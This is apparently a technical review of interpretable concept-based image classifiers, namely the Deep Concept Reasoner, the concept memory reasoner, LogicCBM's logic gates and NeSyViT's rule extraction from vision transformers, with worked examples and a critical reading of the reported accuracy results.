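A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Barbiero and colleagues find one by inverting the truth values of the concepts in the rule, starting with the most relevant, until the prediction changes. They used the area under the confidence curve to measure how quickly the model's confidence dropped as they inverted more concepts. A smaller area is better because it means confidence dropped faster.

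| Task | Deep Concept Reasoner | Decision tree | LIME | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Three hidden numbers | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Arrows | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Molecules | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Barbiero and colleagues used LIME, a post-hoc method, to explain XGBoost, a large combination of decision trees. They claim the lowest value for the Deep Concept Reasoner on three of the four tasks, but the decision tree's unrounded value is slightly lower on exclusive-or. The Deep Concept Reasoner did poorly on the only task in this comparison with real data, predicting whether molecules cause mutations. Its rules for molecules contained 13.6 terms on average, against 4.8 for a decision tree, and gave many concepts equal relevance. The values also varied widely, with reported spreads around 0.4 on most tasks.

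These counterfactuals hold for the rule the model wrote, but not necessarily for the model. In the bunting example, changing "blue nape" to 0 makes the rule false. But a photograph of a bird without a blue nape would have different embeddings, so the model might write a different rule and still predict Painted Bunting.

### Too many rules fit

The main objection to the Deep Concept Reasoner is that people can read its rule but can't see how the model chose it. Debot and Marra, in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, give the example of an object that is yellow and not round. The model can answer yes using the rule "yellow", "NOT round" or "yellow AND NOT round", and the training data don't favour any of them.

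The choice of rule can also determine the answer. Each of $k$ concepts can appear plain, negated or not at all, which gives $3^k$ possible rules. If the truth values are 0 or 1, $2^k$ of these rules are true for a given input and the rest are false. With three concepts, 8 rules are true and 19 are false. For a ripe banana, the rule "a banana is yellow" gives yes and the rule "a banana is NOT yellow" gives no, and both evaluations are correct. If the embeddings already contain the answer, the networks can produce a rule that gives it.

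Nobody can list in advance the rules the model will write. With the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept for CUB, the number of possible rules has 54 digits. Barbiero and colleagues join all the rules from the training data with OR to get an overview of each class, but they acknowledge that it may not match the model's exact reasoning. A new input can also produce a rule that never occurred in training.

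Debot and Marra show how much the rules depend on the temperature. They trained the model on addition, this time with digit labels, and collected its rules for "the sum is 3":

| Temperature | Number of different rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | "First digit is 3"; "first digit is NOT 7" |
| 1 | 25 | "Second digit is 1", with NOT for most other digits |
| 10 | 4 | "First digit is 1 AND second digit is 2", with NOT for all other digits |

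Only the highest temperature gave the four correct rules, but accuracy hardly changed between temperatures, so accuracy can't be used to choose one. Anyone who knows how to add can choose the right temperature by reading the rules, but someone trying to discover unknown rules, for example about a disease, can't check them this way.

### A memory of rules

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, respond by limiting the model to a fixed number of rules per class, which it learns during training. Each rule in this memory, or rulebook, assigns every concept one of three roles: plain, negated or irrelevant. A selector network processes the input and gives each rule $s$ a probability $p(s \mid x)$. The prediction is

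$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{n_R} p(s \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{k} t_{si},$$

where $n_R$ is the number of rules. The factor $t_{si}$ is the probability of concept $i$ if the concept is plain in rule $s$, one minus that probability if it is negated, and 1 if it is irrelevant. This is attention in the strict sense, because the selector's weights come from a softmax, sum to 1 and form a weighted average.

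Suppose the memory for the Painted Bunting has a rule for males, "blue nape AND NOT white belly", and one for the green females, "NOT blue nape AND grey legs AND NOT white belly". On the earlier photograph, the first rule gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and the second 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.04. If the selector weights the rules 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction is about 0.73.

Training also rewards rules that resemble the examples they apply to. When the selector uses a rule for a member of the class, each concept contributes a factor of 1 if its role in the rule matches the example, 0.5 if the rule omits it and 0 if its role contradicts the example. Each rule therefore includes every concept that all its examples share, whereas the entropy-based network includes as few concepts as possible. Debot and Marra illustrate this with a car that must stop at red lights, in both cloudy and clear weather. The model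 learns "red AND cloudy" and "red AND NOT cloudy" if it has room for two rules, but only "red" if it has room for one.

As a result, the rules can get very long. The rule for the Sooty Albatross has 112 terms because it requires 19 attributes to be present and the other 93 to be absent. A typical rule from the entropy-based network is far shorter.

### How much the selector does

To prevent leakage, Debot and colleagues rounded all concept values to 0 or 1 in every model they compared. The table shows accuracy for every dataset except CUB, where it shows ROC AUC on ten species and random guessing would score 50%.

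| Task | Bottleneck with decision tree | Concept Embedding Model | Deep Concept Reasoner | Memory Reasoner | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.7% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| Addition without concepts for 0 and 1 | 77.6% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | 49.6% | 65.4% | 35.7% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| CUB | 51.8% | 57.0% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 64.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 83.2% | 83.3% | 67.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

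The Memory Reasoner did well throughout. The Deep Concept Reasoner did much worse than its 2023 accuracy would suggest, particularly on CelebA and CUB. The rounding may be responsible, but Debot and colleagues also used a different fuzzy logic and temperature, and the table doesn't show the effect of each change separately.

The Memory Reasoner's accuracy on incomplete concept sets must depend on information from outside the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that, with three rules, the Memory Reasoner can match any ordinary yes-or-no classifier, whatever concepts the model is given. One rule is always true, one requires all concepts to be present, and one requires all to be absent. For any input, the selector can answer yes by picking a true rule or no by picking a false one. The researchers acknowledge that the selector's choice alone would then determine the answer.

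Trained models contain such rules. In one experiment on CelebA, the only concept was "five o'clock shadow", and the model had to predict whether a person was male, had black hair or had wavy hair. For each of these labels, it learned exactly the rules from the proof, which are "always", "shadow" and "NOT shadow". Its accuracy stayed high as the number of concepts fell from 37 to one, while the bottleneck models' accuracy dropped sharply. One concept can't contain that much information about hair, so the selector must have taken it from the image.

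The restaurant reviews have twelve concepts, but the selector still has a lot of freedom. The rulebooks for "positive" and "negative" each contain a rule that is always true, and rules that require the food to be good and bad at the same time. Ordinary-looking rules also overlap. If a review reports bad food, praises neither the service nor the ambience and doesn't mention the noise, it satisfies a rule for "positive" and another for "negative". Debot and colleagues describe the rules as meaningful, but a reader can't tell from the rules alone how the model would classify such a review.

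When the concepts are complete, the prediction depends on the rules. On addition, the model learned every correct rule in every run, and its selector used the predicted concepts instead of the image. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 97.3% to 100%, compared with 94.1% for the Deep Concept Reasoner.

### Editing the rules

A fixed memory also lets people change the rules. Debot and colleagues tested this by giving the addition model too few rules per sum, which forced it to merge some. For example, one rule for 8 allowed the first digit to be 3 or 4 and the second to be 4 or 5. This covers 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 but also 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, so the selector had to avoid the rule for those last two pairs. Halfway through training, the researchers added the rule "3 and 5" by hand. The model learned to use it, and the merged rule became "4 and 4". This kind of repair worked in all runs.

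The experimenters knew the right rules, as with the CLEVR-Hans corrections. In another test, they filled the memory with rules from a decision tree for the restaurant reviews and didn't let the model learn any of its own. The model was still more accurate than the tree, because the selector could choose when to apply each rule.

Debot and colleagues suggest that users could also ban a concept from the rules to remove a bias. This would work only in part, because even if a user bans "male" from every rule, the selector can still recognise men in the photograph and choose different rules for them.

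### Checking the rules before use

Since the memory is finite, a program can check whether the model will ever break a given requirement. Suppose that Painted Buntings must never have a white belly. Both rules in the example contain "NOT white belly", so the requirement holds whichever rule the selector picks. To automate this, Debot and colleagues turn the memory into one logical formula. For a memory with the rules "$c_1$" and "$c_1$ AND NOT $c_2$", it is

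$$(s_1 \oplus s_2) \land \big(y \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \land c_1) \lor (s_2 \land c_1 \land \neg c_2)\big),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ state which rule the selector picked and $\oplus$ means that exactly one of them is true. A requirement such as "$y$ only if $c_1$" holds for the model if it follows from this formula. A simple checker can try all combinations of true and false, and standard verification software can handle larger cases. No such check is possible for the Deep Concept Reasoner, which can write any rule.

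Debot and colleagues confirmed that the addition model never relies on two different digits for the same image. They also report that the CelebA model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. One of its three rules for wavy hair, though, requires all twelve concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond hair". They dismiss this rule as always false because nobody is both bald and blond, but the concept encoder predicts each attribute separately and could output both. The guarantee therefore needs an added assumption about the encoder.

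Rules that are always true cause a bigger problem. If the memory for "positive" contains one, no requirement of the form "never positive when the food is bad" can hold, because the selector might pick that rule for any review. The check is most useful where the concepts are complete and the model doesn't need such a rule. Even then, it covers only predicted concepts, so if the encoder misses a white belly, the model can still predict a Painted Bunting.

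### Later versions

Debot and Marra combined the two systems. One half of their model writes a rule and the other half selects the most similar rule from a memory. They tested the model only on addition. When the memory had room for only two rules per sum, the writing half classified 99.9% of the training examples correctly and the memory half 13.3%. With room for twenty, the figures were 99.9% and 98.0%. Users can therefore tell from a large gap in accuracy that the memory is too small, even if they don't know the correct rules. For a given sum, the two halves used the same rule in 98.9% of the examples where that sum was the right answer and in 74.2% of the others.

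Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extend the memory to the concepts themselves. Their model predicts some concepts directly from the input and derives the others through rules. It ranks the concepts during training, and a rule may use only higher-ranked ones, which prevents circular definitions. Because some concepts are derived from others, correcting one can also correct those that depend on it. If a user corrects "grey bill" to true, a rule such as "black bill if NOT grey bill" could remove a mistaken "black bill", provided the selector picks that rule. They report accuracy on a par with the best existing models, and they stress that the rules show how the model uses its concepts, not causal relationships in the world.

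*CLMN* (2025) applies the role and relevance networks of the Deep Concept Reasoner to language models. The paper acknowledges that the rules alone would classify poorly because they don't make full use of the text's feature vectors. Such rules describe the prediction more than they produce it.

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) returns to a finite set of expressions, which need not be logical rules. It describes models like the Deep Concept Reasoner as having an infinite memory and argues that this makes them more prone to reasoning shortcuts and leakage, since information from the input can bypass the concepts through the choice of expression. A finite memory limits how much information can bypass the concepts this way, but does not prevent it. A selector with five rules can convey only five different messages about the image, but two are enough for a yes-or-no answer. In the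 hierarchical model of 2025, two rules per concept are enough to match any ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

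## Logic gates between concepts and classes

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the class scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. In the Deep Concept Reasoner and the Memory Reasoner, the photograph influences which rule applies, and information about the answer can bypass the concepts through that choice. LogicCBM has neither a selector nor attention, so comparing it with the ordinary concept bottleneck gives a rough idea of what logic adds on its own.

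### What a linear layer cannot express

Most bottleneck models end in a linear layer, which multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. Vemuri and colleagues show why this can be insufficient using the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on its environment. Suppose a linear layer computes the score $w_1a + w_2b + t$ from white fur $a$ and brown fur $b$, and predicts "arctic fox" when the score is above 0. An animal with exactly one of the colours needs a positive score, so $w_1 + t > 0$ and $w_2 + t > 0$. An animal with neither or both must not get a positive score, so $t \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + t \le 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2t > 0$, but adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2t \le 0$, so no values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $t$ satisfy all four.

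A linear layer can still identify the fox in some cases. If no animal in the data has both colours, "white OR brown" is enough, and a linear layer can express OR. Having several classes can also help, because the correct class only needs the highest score. Suppose animals with neither colour form one class and animals with both form another, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the animal has white or brown respectively, and 0 otherwise. Then the scores $0$ for the fox, $0.5 - a - b$ for the class with neither colour and $a + b - 1.5$ for the class with both classify all four combinations correctly.

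### Sixteen gates

A gate on two concepts assigns an output to each of the four combinations of present and absent, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. Two of them are constant, four pass on a single concept or its negation, and ten combine both concepts. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) made these gates trainable by treating each input as a probability. The output is then the probability that the gate would give 1 if the inputs were independent. For exclusive-or (XOR), this is

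$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b = a + b - 2ab.$$

With white fur at 0.9 and brown fur at 0.2, the result is 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74. The table shows some other gates for the same values.

| Gate | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ AND $b$ | $ab$ | 0.18 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | $a + b - ab$ | 0.92 |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | $a + b - 2ab$ | 0.74 |
| $a$ AND NOT $b$ | $a - ab$ | 0.72 |
| IF $a$ THEN $b$ | $1 - a + ab$ | 0.28 |

All sixteen formulas consist of a constant plus multiples of $a$, $b$ and $ab$. A linear layer already has every term except $ab$, so the gates add the product of two concepts.

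The independence assumption can make a gate's output wrong. If a coat is either white or brown and the encoder can't tell which, it may give each colour 0.5. Exactly one colour is present, so the XOR gate should output 1, but it outputs 0.5.

### From concept pairs to class scores

LogicCBM assigns two concepts to each gate neuron. In one version, the model learns a weight for every concept and takes the two with the highest weights. Random pairs worked equally well, so Vemuri and colleagues used those in their experiments.

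Each neuron has sixteen non-negative weights $g_i$ that sum to 1, one for each type of gate. It computes all sixteen outputs $z_i(a,b)$, multiplies them by their weights and passes on the largest result:

$$\hat{z} = \max_i \; g_i\, z_i(a,b).$$

Suppose a neuron has learned weights of 0.5 for XOR, 0.3 for OR and 0.2 for the gate that is always true:

| White fur | Brown fur | XOR × 0.5 | OR × 0.3 | True × 0.2 | Neuron's output |
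|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When both colours are present, this neuron's output comes from OR, even though a reader would call it an XOR neuron. The networks that LogicCBM borrows its gates from avoid this mismatch. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) explains that they average the weighted outputs during training. After training, they keep only the gate with the largest weight and use inputs of 0 or 1. In LogicCBM, the active gate can change from image to image, so Vemuri and colleagues had to average the active gates over all images of a class of scenes to chart the gates used for that class.

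A final linear layer computes a weighted sum of the neuron outputs for each class, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities. On CUB, 250 gate neurons connect 312 attributes to 200 species. The model is trained jointly, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the error on the concept labels.

### Accuracy

The table compares LogicCBM with three other concept bottleneck models. One replaces the linear layer with a multilayer network, and another rounds its concept values to 0 or 1. AwA2 has 85 attributes, and the concepts for CIFAR-100 came from a language model.

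| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 75.20% | 88.81% | 55.39% |
| Multilayer predictor | 72.63% | 89.15% | 65.00% |
| Rounded concepts | 63.57% | 82.97% | 47.40% |
| LogicCBM | 81.13% | 90.04% | 68.46% |

LogicCBM is the most accurate on all three datasets, although the gain on AwA2 is small. On CIFAR-100, the multilayer predictor uses no logic but still achieves about ten points of the thirteen-point gain. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs with more than 500 classes, LogicCBM and the plain bottleneck both reach about 85% accuracy.

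The six-point gain on CUB looks less impressive next to other results for plain bottlenecks. The joint model of Koh and colleagues reached 80.1% with 112 cleaned-up attributes, while *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports about 70% for sequential and independent training. Differences in setup can therefore affect accuracy more than the gates do. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences in CUB accuracy.

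The arctic fox example can't explain the gains on AwA2 and CIFAR-100 either. Both datasets assign concept labels to whole classes, so every member of class $i$ has the same description $m_i$. A linear layer can separate any set of distinct descriptions by giving class $i$ the score $c \cdot m_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_i \rVert^2$, which is highest for the description closest to the concept values $c$. If the concept values were correct, gates wouldn't improve classification. They must help by making better use of imperfect or graded values, or by changing what the concept encoder learns.

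On CUB, Vemuri and colleagues trained the gates directly on the true concept labels, without images, and reached 64% accuracy. This beat the 51% of the sparsely connected ψ network but was 17 points below LogicCBM's accuracy on photographs. The concept values predicted by the encoder must therefore contain information about the species that the labels lack. Some of this information may be legitimate, such as how blue a wing is.

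Accuracy also depended on $\alpha$, which was only 0.01 in the main CUB experiment. Raising it to 0.1 cut accuracy from 81.55% in the best run to 47.16%, and a value of 1 gave 41.9%. The model seems to classify species well only when its concept scores can depart from the concept labels. The drop could also come from slower learning of the species, and Vemuri and colleagues don't show the same test for the plain bottleneck. But Saralajew and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a different model, where joint training raised the species accuracy obtainable with the concept scores from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

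Vemuri and colleagues instead measure "concept alignment", which is how similar the concept values are across images of one class. On CUB it rose from 0.86 to 0.93. This doesn't show that the concepts are correct, because an encoder that recognised the species and gave every image of it the same standard values would score a perfect 1, even though a male and a female Painted Bunting should have different values.

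### Recovering known rules

Vemuri and colleagues also used three artificial tasks with known rules. XOR has two inputs. 2XOR has three, and its class is true when exactly one or all three are present. For CLEVR-Logic, they defined each class by a formula such as "sphere XOR cone" and generated about 20 scenes of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders per class.

LogicCBM found the right formula each time. The Deep Concept Reasoner also solved XOR, but it has only AND, OR and NOT, so it needs two clauses for "$c_1$ XOR $c_2$" and four clauses of three terms for 2XOR. It has 180 parameters on XOR and 783 on 2XOR, while LogicCBM has 16 and 48. On three CLEVR-Logic rules, LogicCBM made no errors in two training runs, while the Deep Concept Reasoner's error rates were 0.4%, 0.5% and 1.7%.

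These tasks are easy for LogicCBM because the correct answer is among the gates it can select. The model for XOR is a single neuron that selects from sixteen gates, only one of which fits the truth table. In the CLEVR-Logic model, the gates are also the class outputs, with no linear layer after them, so the rule itself is the classifier, as in a decision tree. On photographs, every class depends on a weighted sum of many gates, so success on CLEVR-Logic is weak evidence that the formulas for birds are right.

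### Correcting the gates

Vemuri and colleagues tested interventions on misclassified CUB photographs. In the other models, they replaced 4, 8 or 10 random concept values with the true ones. In LogicCBM, where each gate takes two concepts, they recomputed half as many gate outputs from the true concept values. LogicCBM recovered the correct species most often, but the axis of the published plot ends at 14%, so at least 86% of the mistakes remained after ten corrections.

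A birdwatcher would naturally correct a concept such as "grey bill" rather than overwrite a gate, and the corrected value should then reach every gate that uses that concept. In this test, a second gate with the same concept keeps the old, mistaken value. Correcting a concept might also have no effect, because about a fifth of the 312 attributes end up in none of the 250 gates if the random pairs are independent draws.

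The paper introduces Concept Correction Gain (CCG), the average rise in the probability of the true class when one concept or gate in a misclassified image is set to its true value. The method corrects the concept or gate whose final-layer weights differ most between the predicted and the true class. On CUB, CCG was 0.5228 for LogicCBM, 0.2102 for the plain bottleneck, and between 0.117 and 0.358 for the other methods. LogicCBM also had the higher score on AwA2 (0.485 against 0.377), CIFAR-100 (0.410 against 0.078) and SUN (0.616 against 0.252).

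A gain of 52 percentage points from one correction is large, but the average covers only the samples "that get corrected". If this means images whose prediction became right, as the description suggests, a model could score well even if corrections rarely work, as long as they have a strong effect when they do. High sensitivity is also a risk, because an error in a gate can presumably change the probability about as much as a correction can.

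### What the gates explain

Vemuri and colleagues call LogicCBM "highly interpretable", but its random pairing of concepts is a problem for that claim. AwA2 has 3,570 possible pairs of attributes and the model uses 60, so the chance that "white" and "brown" share a gate is under 2%. The accuracy therefore can't depend on finding meaningful pairs like these two fur colours. When "throat colour white" and "leg colour orange" appear together in a formula for a bird, it is probably because they were paired at random. Vemuri and colleagues also tried pairing "correlated" concepts, which gave similar accuracy on CUB and AwA2 and lower accuracy on CIFAR-100. But their procedure picks the concepts with the highest average values, and two common concepts aren't necessarily correlated.

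The choice of gates affects accuracy. With only AND, OR, the two constants and the four single-concept gates, accuracy fell to 63.32% on CUB, 86.39% on AwA2 and 59.45% on CIFAR-100. Vemuri and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of gates is important. However, the reduced model could have come close to a plain bottleneck by letting each gate pass one concept through, yet it scored 12 points below the plain bottleneck on CUB. At least part of the drop probably comes from how the gate layer trains, so the result doesn't measure how much classifying birds depends on exclusive-or.

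The formulas look rather like those of a linear model. In the conference version, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026) print the leading terms for the Painted Bunting and the Black-billed Cuckoo. The four largest weights, between 0.50 and 0.66 in size, belong to single concepts such as "forehead colour blue". No printed gate with two concepts has a weight above 0.17. The unprinted terms also count, since each class score sums all 250 gates.

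Single gates are also hard to interpret as facts about a class. In one gate for the Ringed Kingfisher, a spotted wing implies black upperparts. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every bird without spotted wings satisfies it. The supplement to *LogicCBMs* (2026) gives the rule that conference rooms have "either both a glass and an audience or neither", which is also true of an empty beach. Such a gate helps identify a class only through its weight and its combination with other gates, neither of which appears in the sentence describing it.

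Some concept names are also suspect. The supplement's sample concepts for the Black-footed Albatross, a dark brown seabird, include a red belly, red wings and a blue back. This may be a mistake in the printed list, but if names and values were also mismatched in the experiments, the formulas would be wrong even if the gates work well.

Vemuri and colleagues tested none of this on people. Vemuri (2026) repeats the claim of improved interpretability in *Learning Through Concepts*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, and supports it with the artificial tasks and CCG.

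### Longer formulas and later work

Stacking gate layers allows formulas with more than two concepts, but it has not yet improved accuracy on photographs. CUB accuracy fell from 81.55% with one layer to 77.62% with two and 58.76% with three. The two deeper models also had narrower layers (125 and 60 gates per layer, respectively), so depth may not be the only cause. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes how training signals generally weaken as they pass through stacked soft gates. For example, the output of the XOR formula changes with $a$ at the rate $1 - 2b$, so when $b$ is 0.5, the encoder gets no signal through that neuron for adjusting $a$.

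*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) wrongly lists LogicCBM among methods that need logical rules as additional supervision. LogicCBM learns its gates from concept and class labels alone. The more relevant *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* reports that algebraic formulas outperform strict Boolean rules by up to 65% when there are many concepts. For classification, its symbolic version builds formulas from addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations can produce $a + b - 2ab$ and every other soft gate, and the model can choose which concepts to multiply instead of relying on random pairs.

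## Extracting rules from vision transformers

Most concept bottleneck models, including LogicCBM, need names for their concepts before training starts. NeSyViT, a system from the University of Texas at Dallas, adds the names last. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) train a vision transformer until each neuron in a set is close to either on or off for every image. They then learn a logic program over those neurons before naming them. The program can therefore classify photographs correctly even if every name in it is wrong.

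### Filters as ready-made terms

The filters of a convolutional network are natural candidates for the terms of a rule. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs. In networks that recognise scenes, filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to particular objects, such as beds. *ERIC* (2020) approximated a convolutional network by rules over its filters, and *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) obtained shorter and more accurate rules.

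NeSyFOLD starts from a trained convolutional network. It reduces each filter's map to one number, the overall strength of the response. A filter counts as active if this number exceeds 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. Each image becomes a row of zeros and ones, one for each filter. A rule-learning algorithm turns the rows into a program, which replaces all the layers after the last convolutional one.

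A vision transformer has no such filters, and its patch vectors mix information from the whole image. The final classification usually depends on one extra vector, the classification token, which collects information from the patches through attention. In the transformer that Padalkar and Gupta use, this token has 768 numbers, and ordinary training doesn't tie any one of them to a bed or a sink. Networks also tend to store more features than they have neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives this as the reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

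### Training neurons to be on or off

Padalkar and Gupta replace the transformer's final classifier with a layer of 128 neurons called the sparse concept layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the classification token's numbers, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The idea comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a few active features. Unlike an autoencoder, this layer doesn't have to reconstruct the original activity from its features, so it can discard anything the classification doesn't need.

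The training loss has three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{contrast}} + \beta L_{\text{entropy}} + \gamma L_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The contrastive term pulls images of the same class together. With $z_i$ for the normalised vector of neuron values for image $i$, $P(i)$ for the other images of its class in the training batch, and $A(i)$ for all the other images in the batch, its value for one image is

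$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the batch contains a bedroom, a second bedroom and a kitchen, and the similarity to the first bedroom is 0.9 for the second bedroom and 0.1 for the kitchen. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, the fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22) = 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If the kitchen were as similar to the first bedroom as the second bedroom is, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

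The entropy term is the average of $-z\log z - (1-z)\log(1-z)$ over all neurons and images. It is 0.69 for a neuron at 0.5 and 0.06 for one at 0.99, so minimising it pushes values towards 0 or 1. This penalty applies to each neuron separately, whereas the entropy-based network of Barbiero and colleagues penalises the spread of weight across concepts. The sparsity term is the average neuron value, and minimising it keeps most neurons off.

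After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1, using 0.5 as the threshold. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had attributed NeSyFOLD's loss of accuracy to rounding values that the network had never learned to keep near 0 or 1. To fix this in convolutional networks, they assigned a few filters to each class and trained them towards 1 on that class and 0 on the others. In one variant, they picked the filters at random.

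Padalkar and Gupta gave the three terms of the NeSyViT loss weights of 2, 1 and 1 for photographs of scenes. For traffic signs they used 4, 0.001 and 0.001, and the rules still classified 98% of the signs correctly. The contrastive term may therefore contribute most to the rules' accuracy.

None of the three loss terms refers to objects. The contrastive term uses class labels, so a neuron that is on for every bedroom and off for every other room fully satisfies it, whether or not a bed is visible. The loss therefore encourages neurons to detect whole classes, and a rule such as "bedroom if neuron 106 is on" explains little if neuron 106 is a bedroom detector.

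### Default rules with exceptions

The program comes from FOLD-SE-M, the version for several classes of an algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, designed for tables of data. It learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. Their standard example is about birds:

```
flies(X)    :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". A bird flies unless the program can show that it is abnormal, and penguins are abnormal.

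To learn such a rule, the algorithm begins with one that covers every example and adds conditions that keep the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. It compares possible conditions using a score based on Gini impurity:

$$\frac{tp \cdot fp}{(tp+fp)^2} + \frac{tn \cdot fn}{(tn+fn)^2},$$

where $tp$ and $fp$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that meet the condition, and $fn$ and $tn$ are the numbers that don't. Zero is a perfect split. Suppose there are ten bedrooms and ten other rooms. A neuron that is on for nine bedrooms and one other room scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. One that is on for all ten bedrooms and five other rooms scores 0.22, so the first is the better condition.

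If the rule still covers negative examples, the algorithm swaps the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exceptions in the same way, so exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Two settings limit the program's length. In NeSyViT, the default part of a rule may cover at most 0.8 negative examples for each positive one, and the algorithm drops rules that cover too few training examples.

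Wang and Gupta report that their score greatly reduces the number of rules compared with information gain, the usual criterion. The score made almost no difference on decision trees for 19 data sets, and they leave the reason for further study.

### A program for three rooms

For photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, NeSyViT learned this program:

```
target(X,'bedroom')  :- bed1(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).
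target(X,'kitchen')  :- refrigerator2(X).
```

Each term is one neuron. The long name belongs to a neuron that matched four kinds of object, and the digits distinguish neurons with overlapping names. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class.

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen gives these three neurons the values 0.03, 0.98 and 0.96, which round to 0, 1 and 1. The first rule fails because "bed1" is off. The second fails because it requires its neuron to be off, and that neuron is on. The third rule applies, so the answer is "kitchen". For a bathroom, all three neurons would typically be off, so the second rule would apply.

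The program looks simpler than it is because its rules are applied in order. On its own, the second rule would classify any bedroom without kitchen equipment as a bathroom. The full condition for a bathroom is "NOT bed1 AND NOT" the neuron with the long name, and the full condition for a kitchen has three terms. Written as independent rules, the program has six terms instead of three, which matters when comparing its size with that of formulas in disjunctive normal form. The program would also classify a photograph of a beach as a bathroom if all three neurons stayed off.

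When there are ten kinds of room to classify, exceptions appear in the rules. One rule in the appendix to Padalkar and Gupta's preprint classifies an image as a dining room if neuron 122 is on, unless neuron 97 is also on. The next rule classifies every remaining image with neuron 122 on as an office.

### Accuracy and size

Padalkar and Gupta tested NeSyViT on scenes from the Places collection (5,000 photographs per class) and on German traffic signs. The table shows accuracy and the number of terms in the program. The NeSyFOLD figures are for its sparse-filter version, where training ties each class to a few strongly responding filters.

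| Classes | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Terms | Convolutional network | NeSyFOLD | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 | 97% | 92% | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 | 94% | 86% | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 | 96% | 91% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 | 89% | 78% | 23 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 | 85% | 67% | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 14 | 70% | 44% | 65 |
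| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 | 98% | 85% | 99 |

On average, NeSyViT's programs are 67% shorter than NeSyFOLD's, and using rules no longer lowers accuracy. Padalkar and Gupta report that NeSyFOLD loses an average of 10.14 percentage points of accuracy, but the seven losses they list match the convolutional network's accuracy minus NeSyFOLD's fidelity. Subtracting NeSyFOLD's accuracy instead gives an average loss of 12.3 points.

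The comparison also changes both the type of network and how it learns. The convolutional method of January 2025, which Padalkar and colleagues had already trained for rounding, would have been a closer match. They report that it came within 3% of the original network's accuracy and produced programs 53% smaller than NeSyFOLD's.

The short programs are also consistent with neurons that detect classes. Each program uses about as many different neurons as there are classes: two for two rooms, three for three rooms, about twelve for ten rooms and 44 for 43 traffic signs.

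### Where the five points come from

NeSyViT's reported advantage of 5.14% is in percentage points, as the difference between average accuracies of 98.0% and 92.9%. The published paper also gives it as 5.5% and 5.4%. Half of the total gain comes from the ten rooms, and without them the average gain falls to three points.

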